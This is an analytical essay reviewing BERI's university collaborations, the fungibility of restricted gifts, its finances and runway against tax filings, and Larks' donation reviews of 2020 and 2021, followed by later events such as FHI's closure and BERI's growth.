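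The choice of groups therefore matters a great deal, and BERI was choosing many more of them. In May 2020 sawyer (2020), in *BERI seeking new collaborators*, invited applications from any university-affiliated group or individual working on long-termist projects, meaning those aimed at the long-term future. Larks' lists show what happened next:

| | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Main collaborations | CHAI, CSER, FHI | CHAI, CSER, FHI, Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), Autonomous Learning Laboratory |
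| Trial collaborations | Autonomous Learning Laboratory; SERI; InterACT (Berkeley); Meir Friedenberg and Joe Halpern (Cornell); Baobao Zhang and Sarah Kreps (Cornell); Yale Effective Altruism | InterACT; Friedenberg and Halpern; Tech Policy Lab (Cornell); Yale Effective Altruism; Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity; David Krueger's lab (Cambridge); Dylan Hadfield-Menell's lab (MIT); Anh Han's group (Teesside); Safe Robotics Laboratory (Princeton); Sculpting Evolution (MIT) |

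The total rose from nine to fifteen in a year. BERI promoted two of the six trials from 2020 and kept at least three of the others. The sixth, with Zhang and Kreps, probably continued as the Tech Policy Lab, which Kreps led. If so, BERI had dropped none of the six. It may have chosen very well, or the trials may not have been much of a test, and one year is too short to tell.

The longer list made BERI harder for donors to judge. In 2020, a donor with opinions about CHAI, CSER and FHI knew most of what they needed. A year later, they also had to consider robotics laboratories, a cybersecurity centre, a biotechnology group and a student society, or trust BERI's choice of groups.

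### Restricted gifts

BERI let donors restrict their gifts to particular collaborations, which seems to solve this problem. Larks mentioned this option in both years but guessed in 2021 that small donors' restricted gifts might be about 100% fungible, meaning the restriction would change nothing.

Suppose BERI plans to spend an amount B on a group and already holds R in gifts restricted to it. BERI has to find the rest, B − R, from unrestricted money. A further restricted gift of x need not change how much the group gets if

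x ≤ B − R

because BERI can move the same amount of unrestricted money to other groups. If BERI plans to spend $300,000 on CHAI and has $200,000 restricted to it, a donor's $1,000 for CHAI frees $1,000 that BERI can spend on CSER. The donor may have restricted the gift precisely to avoid CSER. Only a gift of more than $100,000 would force BERI to spend more on CHAI than it had planned.

Larks' guess is reasonable, but it depends on BERI having unrestricted money that it could reallocate. According to Siviq, a website that presents US charities' tax filings, donors had restricted $1.9 million of BERI's $2.37 million in net assets at the end of 2021. Some groups may have been funded entirely by restricted gifts, in which case even a small restricted gift would have reached them in full.

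Large funders can also cancel out a small gift by giving less. According to the EA Forum's entry on BERI, Tallinn had given it more than $7 million by July 2022, and Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million. Restrictions set by these funders were much more likely to affect BERI's spending than those set by small donors. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for stipends on SERI's summer research fellowship, and BERI would probably not have found that much for the fellowship from its unrestricted funds.

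A small donor who liked most of BERI's groups would have done better to give without restrictions. BERI needed unrestricted money for anything its large donors had not specified, and its unrestricted net assets fell from $877,719 to $472,118 during 2021.

### Help that goes uncredited

Larks noted in both years that BERI was "apparently quite relaxed" about receiving credit, so researchers did not always acknowledge its help.

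The 2021 filing gives some idea of what was missing. BERI was paying for much more than office administration. Its best-paid employee was a machine-learning research engineer, rather than Bernath, and its best-paid contractor received $160,885 for research.

BERI's survey of its collaborators gives a partial answer. In the comments, one respondent doubted that they could have set up an organisation without BERI. Another had lost BERI's support after leaving a group and had to find help elsewhere. Only one of the 23 people who answered the question thought BERI had made any of their projects slower or more difficult.

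These answers came too late for Larks' 2021 review, and they still do not connect BERI to particular papers. BERI's modesty about its role was pleasant for researchers but did not help donors. BERI could have asked researchers to mention it in their acknowledgements, which would have taken them almost no effort.

### BERI's finances

Larks first reported BERI's finances in 2020. The table compares the two reviews with the tax filings, as presented by Siviq for 2020 and 2021 and by Intellispect for 2022.

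| | 2020 review | 2021 review | Tax filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2019 | $3,500,000 | – | – |
| Spending in 2020 | $3,120,000 | $2,800,000 | $2,804,516 |
| Spending in 2021 | $2,500,000 (planned) | $2,300,000 | $2,449,349 |
| Spending in 2022 | – | $2,000,000 (planned) | $3.4 million |
| Cash and pledges | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,071,093 at the end of 2020; $2,411,501 at the end of 2021 |

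These figures give the following runways:

2020 review: $2.4 million ÷ $2.5 million ≈ 1.0 years

2021 review: $2.4 million ÷ $2.0 million = 1.2 years

Both were within the 18 months or so that Larks considered reasonable, so BERI's reserves were no reason to refuse it money.

The reviews' figures for 2020 spending differ by $320,000, and the filing supports the later one. The first was probably an estimate, since that review came out before the year ended. The filing also shows less cash at the end of 2020 than Larks reported, which would cut the runway in the first review to about 0.8 years. Some of the difference in cash may be December's spending, or pledges that BERI's accountants did not yet count.

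The plan for 2022 was much less accurate. BERI spent about 70% more than it had told Larks it would, and at that rate the $2.4 million would have lasted only about eight months. But BERI also raised $6.9 million in 2022, up from $2.8 million in 2021, so it probably spent more because it had more. A donor who chose not to give to BERI in December 2021 did not leave it short of money.

BERI's total spending for 2019 is a poor measure of its support for universities. In May 2020, sawyer put all such support since 2017 at just over $1 million, far less than BERI spent in 2019 alone. Much of BERI's other spending was on grants.

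BERI had not entirely stopped making grants in 2021, although Larks wrote that year that it had dropped grantmaking and was "essentially entirely focused" on supporting researchers. That year's filing includes a grant of $531,227, more than a fifth of BERI's spending, to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a Californian charity, for further grants related to existential risk. Collaborations accounted for $1.83 million, or three-quarters of spending, which is the right figure for a donor comparing BERI's support work with its cost.

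### What Larks decided

In the coded conclusion to the 2020 review, Larks called BERI "very promising" and said they would "probably be donating". Larks was more definite about the LTFF and about CHAI, which was to get a significant donation. FHI was among the organisations that seemed unlikely to benefit from a little more money, which was again a reason to help it through BERI.

Larks reminded readers that a gift to BERI would also indirectly support CSER. Larks admitted having been "quite harsh" on CSER because much of its work seemed irrelevant, but thought its productivity and focus had improved significantly. This made the indirect support less of a reason to hesitate than it would have been a year earlier.

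Larks raised only one concern about BERI itself, that it was "something of a one-man operation". Larks knew Critch well but knew very little about Bernath.

This concern was justified. BERI had 13 employees in 2021, but most worked for the research groups, and Critch spent about an hour a week on it as president. Its core staff had only one full-time member until 2023, when it grew "from a solo effort to a team of two" (BERI, 2024). Half of the ten favourable comments in the collaborator survey mention the respondent's contact at BERI. This is good evidence that the contact was competent, but also suggests that losing one person could have disrupted the work of fifteen groups.

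Larks could have learned more about Bernath from BERI's annual reports, which from 2020 included predictions for the following year that anybody could later check. Larks may also have learned about Bernath from Jess Riedel, whom the 2020 review thanks in particular for comments on a draft. The 2021 filing lists Riedel among BERI's officers, but Riedel may have joined only after the review came out.

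In 2021 Larks gave to the LTFF and wrote that BERI "probably would have been my second pick". Larks did not explain in the conclusion why the LTFF came ahead of BERI, but praised the fund's support for individual safety researchers and said that many of the best research organisations already had enough money or disclosed too little. When Larks asked other charities which organisation besides their own they would most like to see funded, the LTFF was the clear winner.

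The two choices overlapped because the LTFF gave BERI $250,000 in 2021, probably for the engineer at the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. This was about 5% of the $4.96 million that Larks estimated the fund had granted that year. Larks' earlier complaint about the LTFF's choice of recipients arguably applied to BERI by 2021, although few donors would have known enough to assess this project.

### After the reviews

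Oxford University closed FHI on 16 April 2024. FHI attributed the closure to growing administrative obstacles within the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining staff's contracts.

FHI's closure supports Larks' premise that university groups suffer from their dependence on the university, and shows that Larks put it too mildly, since closure was a greater risk than inefficiency. BERI could spare FHI's researchers some of Oxford's rules, but it could not keep the institute open. A donor who valued FHI mainly as a lasting link to academia would have lost most of what they hoped for, whether they gave directly or through BERI. Research that BERI had already helped with was still useful.

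BERI itself was much less exposed because it had kept adding groups, and by January 2024 it was working with 37. BERI (2022) put its total support for university groups since 2017 at more than $4 million, and by July 2023 BERI put the total at more than $6 million.

Some of BERI's growth has come from outside the model Larks liked. According to Cause IQ, another site that compiles charities' filings, BERI spent $6.95 million in 2023, and its activities included MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. BERI now also sponsors projects that have no charity of their own, handling their finances, staffing and compliance. On its homepage in 2026, BERI mentions policy work and education as well as research.

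On the same page, BERI claims to have supported more than 150 groups and projects and more than 550 people, and spent over $33 million on its programmes since 2017. The number of groups is uncertain, since the page elsewhere gives figures of over 115 and over 105, probably because nobody has updated them. The $33 million presumably includes the grants made with Tallinn's money, so it overstates BERI's spending on helping researchers. Even so, BERI has outlasted the best-known of its first three groups, and it no longer depends on one full-time organiser.
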